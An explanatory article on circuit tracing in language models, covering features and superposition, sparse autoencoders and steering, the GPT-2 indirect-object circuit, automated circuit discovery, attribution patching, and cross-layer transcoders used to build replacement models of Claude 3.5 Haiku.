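# Tracing circuits of features in language models

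## Features and the parts of a language model

Circuit tracing is a set of methods for working out how a language model arrives at a particular output. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, creates the procedure it follows by adjusting billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions are good. Training doesn't produce an explanation of that procedure, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

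Much of the work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps the company's researchers follow. They first look for features, units of the model's internal activity that each respond to one recognisable concept or pattern. They then look for circuits, the processes by which features act on one another to produce an output. To understand circuits, a reader needs some idea of what a feature is and, before that, of how text passes through a model.

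### One prompt through a transformer

The unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" should end with "Sacramento", because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and Los Angeles is in California. Large language models such as Claude and GPT-3 are transformers, a type of neural network that processes this sentence as a row of positions, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word).

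For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

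The stream at the last position starts as just the embedding of "is". A transformer without any layers would have to predict the next word from that alone. Elhage and colleagues found that such a model can at best approximate a table of which token tends to follow which. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not work out "Sacramento", because all the clues to it are at earlier positions.

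Attention layers bring that information across. Each contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes an attention pattern: weights that say how much a position draws on each earlier one (and on itself). Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head then adds to position $i$ the vector

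$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The attention pattern determines which positions the head reads from. The matrix $W_V$ selects what it reads at each position, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result back into the stream. If a head at "is" gave most of its weight to "Bryant", it would copy to "is" some of what earlier layers had written at "Bryant".

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer follows each attention layer and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to write it back. ReLU, a common choice of function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation.

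GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "is" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The model gives the right answer if "Sacramento" has the highest logit.

Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of most of the small models they analyzed because they had had much less success understanding them. Much of the difficulty came from the neurons.

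### Neurons and superposition

Language models would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept, because researchers could then read a model's state neuron by neuron. Some neurons in image-recognition networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and its activity alone doesn't show which of them is present.

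One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the model's activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold three if they may overlap a little.

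For example, suppose a model has two numbers in which to record three concepts: basketball, cookery and Korean text. It gives each concept a direction that points to a different corner of an equilateral triangle. Basketball is $(1, 0)$, cookery is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and Korean text is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To read a concept back, the model takes the dot product of the stored pair with that concept's direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results), then applies ReLU.

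| Concepts in the text | Stored pair | Readings for basketball, cookery, Korean | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Basketball and cookery | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, it is read exactly, because its overlap with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. This is plausible for language, because few texts mention basketball and fewer combine it with cookery and Korean. The example also produces polysemanticity. If the two numbers were neurons, each would respond to unrelated things, because all three concepts change the first number and both cookery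 and Korean text change the second.

Small networks do learn arrangements like this one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented additional ones along overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did so. These results are good evidence that superposition can happen, but the networks had only a few units and used artificial data. Researchers still dispute how far superposition accounts for the polysemantic neurons of real language models.

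The overlap between directions, called interference, remains a problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call its effect on the connections between features a central issue for explaining a model in general, rather than just its behaviour on a single example.

### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, the practical problem is to recover those directions from recordings of a model's activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. Researchers train it on a very large number of activation vectors while the language model itself stays fixed. It approximates each vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$:

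$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and training sets the directions $d_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$. There are many more features than entries in $x$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

so the autoencoder pays for inaccuracy and also pays for every bit of feature activation it uses, at a price $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. The second charge pushes it towards describing each vector with only a few features. In the triangle example, describing cookery's pair $(-0.5, 0.87)$ along the two axes takes amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, which cost 1.37 in total, whereas along cookery's own direction it takes 1. Nothing in the training mentions cookery. The direction is simply the cheapest description of a pattern that keeps coming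 back.

Researchers had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find edges in images. Their use on language models grew rapidly from the autumn of 2023, when two groups published within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggested mapping circuits as a possible application. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 8 billion tokens in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They studied one set of 4,096 features most closely, eight for every neuron.

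Until the following May, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

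The set of features was far from complete. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training text tended to have no feature of their own, while some common ones were split into many narrow features.

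### Labelling a feature and testing it

The features an autoencoder finds are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most, look for what they have in common, and test their guess on other passages, including some that activate it only weakly. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active. No single neuron matched the feature, and the neuron whose activity followed it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

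They also compared features with neurons more broadly. An annotator scored how well an explanation fitted the behaviour of each feature or neuron, without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the annotator could not form a guess. The annotator was one of the paper's own authors, so the result depends on one interested person's judgement, but features also did better in an automated test. Claude labelled each feature or neuron, then used the label to predict which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

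A label that fits the activating texts shows what a feature responds to. To find out whether the model also uses the feature, researchers have to change its activation and observe the output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed it at its highest observed value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model generated Arabic text, consistent with the label.

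Templeton and colleagues did the same in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature, which they labelled "code error", was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the model was given correct code, raising the feature to three times its maximum activation made the model produce an error message for a bug that did not exist. When the code was faulty, setting the feature to a strongly negative value made the model output the result that the code would have given without the bug. Raising a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made the model write that it was the bridge.

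Researchers call this steering. It is strong evidence that a label describes something that can affect the model's output, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in normal use, where activations do not reach ten times the maximum.

Enthusiasm for feature labels has since declined. In 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, that features were vaguer than their labels, and that using them for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. The Arabic feature is consistent with the complaint about vagueness, since its label held up well only at high activations. Ameisen and colleagues also call these methods imperfect, but they consider the features interpretable enough to make their interactions worth studying.

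### From active features to causes

A more basic limit would remain even if every label were exact. Templeton and colleagues ran the Kobe Bryant prompt through Claude 3 Sonnet and switched off every active feature, one at a time, to see how much each contributed to "Sacramento" over "Albany", the model's most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which looks very much like how a person would reason.

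A list of the most active features showed hardly any of this. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Many features are active because the text contains something they respond to, whether or not it matters for the next word. When the researchers changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, whose answer begins with "Boston", the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect.

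Switching features off therefore works better than listing them, at least on this prompt. Templeton and colleagues admit that the prompt was somewhat cherry-picked, and on some others the same procedure found no interesting intermediate steps. Switching a feature off also measures only its effect on the final answer. All five features come from the same layer, so the experiment could not show one of them acting on another. The model may have gone from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles and then to California. It may just as well have gone straight from Bryant to California, with the Lakers and Los Angeles features contributing to the answer separately.

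## What makes a group of components a circuit

To find out whether the Lakers feature acts on the California feature, researchers treat everything a model computes for a prompt as a graph. The nodes are parts of the computation, such as attention heads, neurons or features, and an edge links an earlier node to a later one that it affects directly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges, that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

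Calling a circuit responsible for a behaviour is a causal claim. The behaviour should survive if researchers disable everything outside the circuit, and disappear if they disable the circuit itself.

Several weaker findings can be mistaken for a circuit. Features that are active together may have no influence on one another. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it. Disabling a whole layer can show that the model uses that layer, for example to recall facts. However, a layer does many unrelated things at once, so the result reveals little about the steps involved. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to much of the earlier work on language models.

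### From image recognition to transformers

The idea of a circuit developed in research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that weights connect its features into circuits that people can understand. They called the proposal speculative and supported it with examples.

In one example, neurons respond to curves in a particular orientation. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights that covers a small patch of the image. The positive weights trace the curve when the earlier and later detectors share an orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when their orientations are opposed. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Researchers tested this account by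 setting the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

A larger circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. It has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each side suppresses the other over several layers. Later neurons then respond to both orientations. A network could also detect dog heads from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and its final neurons might respond to the same photographs, so we can tell which method InceptionV1 uses only by examining its connections.

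Polysemantic neurons made this kind of analysis much harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues had no way to separate them.

Circuits are harder to define in transformers than in InceptionV1, where a neuron takes its input from the previous layer through weights that stay the same for every image. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) describes how the residual stream connects each layer to all later ones, so a head in layer 2 can act directly on a head in layer 9. Whether information passes between two positions also depends on the attention pattern, which changes with the text.

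To produce its attention pattern, a head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it could read from, then gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its query, its keys, or the values it copies from the positions it attends to.

### The indirect-object circuit

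Wang and colleagues used this framework to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model can find it by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and outputting the one that remains.

On 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The researchers used this logit difference to measure how much each component contributed.

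They found 26 heads that do most of the work and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it is |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find the first one by way of the record at "went" |
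| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", read these records and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over the name movers' role if those are disabled |

(The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The counts include one duplicate token head and two induction heads whose attention is less clear-cut.)

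To find these heads, the researchers needed to know which components directly affect which others. The standard tool was activation patching, which means running the model on a second prompt, copying one component's activation from that run into a run on the original prompt, and measuring how the output changes. Here the second prompt had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer.

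Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including any effect that passes through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect of one head (the sender) on another component (the receiver):

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its activation from the altered prompt, hold every other attention head at its original activation, and let the MLP layers respond as usual.
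3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver to that value, and let everything after it respond.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Patching three of them lowered the logit difference. These three heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Patching two others raised the logit difference, because those heads normally push against the right answer. The researchers suspect these two heads protect the model from being confidently wrong.

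The researchers next used the name movers' queries as the receiver, which led to the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous token heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. To find out, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that differed only in the name or only in the position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 with an unrelated name, and to −0.99 with the position reversed, which means "John" then had the higher logit. The heads pass on both, but position matters more.

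When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. So a component can be important even if disabling it changes very little. The researchers suggest that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

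When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as their account holds, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink made GPT-2 small prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A sentence that mentioned John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these failures without knowing the circuit.

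The 26 heads leave out a lot of the mechanism. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first one, and the study didn't trace what those layers contribute. A more demanding search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### Automating the search

Tracing the circuit by hand took many rounds of experiments on a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the altered prompts and the kind of node. ACDC then does the following:

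1. Start with the full graph and go to the output node.
2. Take one edge that enters the node, and replace what passes along it with the value from the altered prompts.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move back through the graph to the input.

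"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested the ACDC algorithm on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. It kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

The circuit that ACDC finds can change a lot with the threshold and the measure of performance, and in one case it changed with the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because removing them doesn't hurt performance. Hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for judging ACDC, since the people who made them may have left out important edges.

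The larger practical problem was cost, because each edge needs its own test. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. Let $M$ be the measure of performance, $a$ a component's activation on the original prompt, and $a'$ its activation on the altered one. The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as the activation starts to move away from $a$. The method assumes this rate stays constant all the way to $a'$. The estimates for all components together require one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients.

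Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge in this way and kept those with the highest scores. Their method recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is surprising because the individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Evidently, the estimates still ranked the edges well enough to pick out many of the right ones.

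To see how the overestimate arises, suppose that changing an activation from 0 to $a$ changes the logit difference by $2a - a^2$. The slope at 0 is 2, so attribution patching predicts that moving the activation to 1 will add 2. But the slope shrinks as the activation increases, so the true change is 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this by also measuring how the slope changes. In the example, this second term is −1, which makes the estimate exact. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the changed activation. Earlier corrections covered only the component itself, and in their test, a correction of that kind was worse than none. Their method reduced the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers can also use the size of the second term relative to the original estimate to identify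 unreliable estimates, so they need to correct only those.

Attribution methods have largely replaced ACDC. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of locating circuits on a benchmark of four tasks and five models, and found that the best were attribution methods and methods that train a mask to decide which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions also helped in a competition built on the benchmark.

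### From heads to features

An attention head often does several jobs, so even an accurate circuit of heads can be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues built circuits from features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in these activations. They kept the missing part in the graph as error nodes, so that the features and errors add up to the model's actual activations.

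They then used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much more likely the model was to predict "are" than "is". Attribution patching can estimate how much each feature contributes to this difference. Because the model was small, the researchers could use a more accurate version that combines gradients from ten points between the two activations. They averaged the effects over many pairs, kept the features and errors with large effects, and selected the edges in a similar way.

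With features as the nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuit also includes error nodes, and a single error node can contain a lot of uninterpreted information. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream sharply reduced performance.

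A circuit of 86 nodes for prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like" has two pathways. Features in one pathway detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Features in the other detect the end of the clause and help carry this information past the plural noun "managers". The circuit is small enough to read, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

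The researchers also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and it largely did. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, inspected each one, and judged that 55 were unrelated to profession. They set those 55 to zero, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

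The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
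| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers chose the features without using examples that separate gender from profession, yet the repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. They did use such examples to choose the 55 neurons, because hardly any neurons were interpretable enough to judge by inspection, and the result was still much worse. These results are good evidence that the features were meaningful and that the classifier relied on them. They are weaker evidence about the edges, because the repair removed features without using the connections between them.

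### Circuits for a task and circuits for a prompt

The indirect-object circuit and the verb circuits are task circuits, which describe what matters on average over many prompts of one kind. Researchers can also trace a prompt circuit, which describes how the model produced one output from one text.

A task circuit can show how a model usually handles a type of sentence and predict what it will do with new examples, as the indirect-object circuit did when "Mary" appeared twice. But averaging over prompts can combine mechanisms that never operate together. If a model used one method for half the prompts and another for the rest, the average would contain both at half strength and would not correctly describe how the model handled any of them.

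Marks and colleagues found something similar when they grouped texts automatically and traced a circuit for each group. One group seemed to reflect a single skill, continuing a sequence. Its circuit contained general features for what comes next, but also narrow features that recognise a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" and help the model predict "4".

Averages over many prompts also reveal little about how well a circuit explains rare behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors, using 60,000 indirect-object prompts, 640 of which the model got wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on almost 99% of these prompts but explain none of its errors.

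The choice of altered prompts also limits what a task circuit explains. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts also called for a name after "to", so whatever makes the model expect a name there was the same in both versions and had no effect on the measurements. Their circuit explains why the model chooses "Mary" over "John", but not why it chooses a name at all.

A prompt circuit avoids the averaging and doesn't need a template, so it is better suited to a question like the one about Kobe Bryant, or to a strange answer that a model has given only once. But it supports claims only about that prompt. The model might use a different circuit if the question mentioned another player or had a different word order, and researchers have to trace more prompts to find out. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for the indirect-object task, with prompts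 that put the two names in either order.

Ameisen and colleagues also start from single prompts when tracing circuits. They keep Marks and colleagues' use of features as nodes, but learn the features differently so that the connections between them are easier to calculate.

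## Replacing the model's layers with readable features

Marks and colleagues could only estimate the connections between their sparse-autoencoder features, because an MLP layer usually lies between one feature and the next. MLP layers are nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one varies with the text.

Suppose one feature is active on surnames and another inside brackets. A neuron in the next MLP layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b - 1)$, where $s$ and $b$ are the activations of the two features. A surname raises the neuron from 0 to 1 inside brackets, where $b$ is 1, but leaves it at 0 outside them, where $b$ is 0. An experiment on a single text would therefore find either a strong connection between the surname feature and the neuron or none, depending on whether the surname was in brackets.

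Real features are harder to connect than this, because each one typically spreads over very many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one text might show that this feature activates some feature after the MLP layer, but not whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one.

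### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues dealt with this problem by replacing the MLP layer itself. A transcoder is a second network that learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the MLP layer's input, using only a few active features at a time. Other researchers had suggested the idea but not explored it in detail. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP layer, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

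The first equation gives the activation of every feature, and the second adds up what the active features write. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP layer's, and the second penalizes feature activation, as in a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output rather than its own input.

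In the example above, a transcoder could learn a feature for surnames in brackets that replaces the neuron. The nonlinearity would then be inside a feature that a person can label, rather than between two features. An earlier feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. The earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one at that position is therefore its activation multiplied by a fixed number. The activation depends on the text, but researchers can calculate the fixed number from the two vectors without running the model.

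Researchers can do the same for token embeddings to see which tokens would activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Polish.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these connections are informative enough to identify a feature. They picked features at random from GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each responds to without reading any text that activates it. In one case, they traced what contributed to a feature in a passage where it was strongly active, keeping the words hidden. The contributors were semicolon features at the same position and, through attention heads, features for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier positions. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the passage turned out to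 contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A blind test like this is more convincing than explaining a feature whose meaning is already known, but they did only nine such studies.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as autoencoder features. Researchers examined 50 of each from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also reproduced the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders with a similar number of active features. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the autoencoders.

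The fixed connection strengths between transcoder features are of limited use as a general map of the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections link features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so these connections probably never affect the model. On a single prompt, researchers can avoid most of this problem by considering only the active features.

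### Cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder, called a per-layer transcoder, for each MLP layer. Circuits built from these often contain the same concept many times. One likely reason is that the residual stream vector tends to grow longer from layer to layer, so anything written early becomes relatively small unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition.

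A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent all the repetitions with one feature. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. Unlike with ReLU, the threshold can be higher than zero, so weak responses to unrelated text don't count as activity. The CLT's approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

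$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

This sums what the features in layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers write to layer $\ell$. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so it can write something different to each. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a feature in the first layer has 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last has one. The CLT has 153 decoder matrices in total, compared with 17 for a set of per-layer transcoders.

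Training adjusts all the layers together. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ and their approximations, added up over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

The second part is a charge for using features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

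Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $c$, which sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Tanh rises from 0 and flattens out just below 1. If the quantity in brackets is 0.5, the feature's penalty is 0.46 (before multiplying by $\lambda$). If it is 3, the penalty is 0.995, and doubling it to 6 adds almost nothing. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, and it does little to weaken a feature that is already strongly active.

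Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of various sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and on a small research model with 18 layers, 17 of which contain an MLP. The table gives the results for the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
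| Reconstruction error (normalised) | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

On the 18-layer model, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token, so it is practical to examine the active ones individually. The error on Claude 3.5 Haiku is almost twice as large as on the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has three times as many features and has more of them active at a time. Larger CLTs had lower errors on both models, and their features scored better on automated tests of interpretability.

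### The replacement model

With a trained CLT, researchers can build a replacement model, which is the original model with the CLT's features in place of its MLP layers and its attention layers unchanged. If the replacement model behaved just like the original, a circuit made of its features would be a plausible account of how the original works.

The most likely next token in the replacement model built on the 18-layer model matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the result. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The CLT did better on this test than per-layer transcoders.

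A 50% match is too low to treat the replacement as a substitute for the original model. The match is low partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The CLT's output at one layer is slightly wrong, so the next layer's features receive an input slightly different from any the original model would have produced. The CLT learned only from the original model's activations, so it was not trained to correct for its own errors.

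### The local replacement model

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that exactly reproduces the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt. To build it, they run the original model on the prompt, record what happens, and make two changes to the replacement model.

The first change is to add error terms, much as Marks and colleagues did with their autoencoders. The researchers add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's approximation as a constant at every layer and token position, so approximation errors don't carry over to the next layer. Each constant becomes an error node in the resulting graph.

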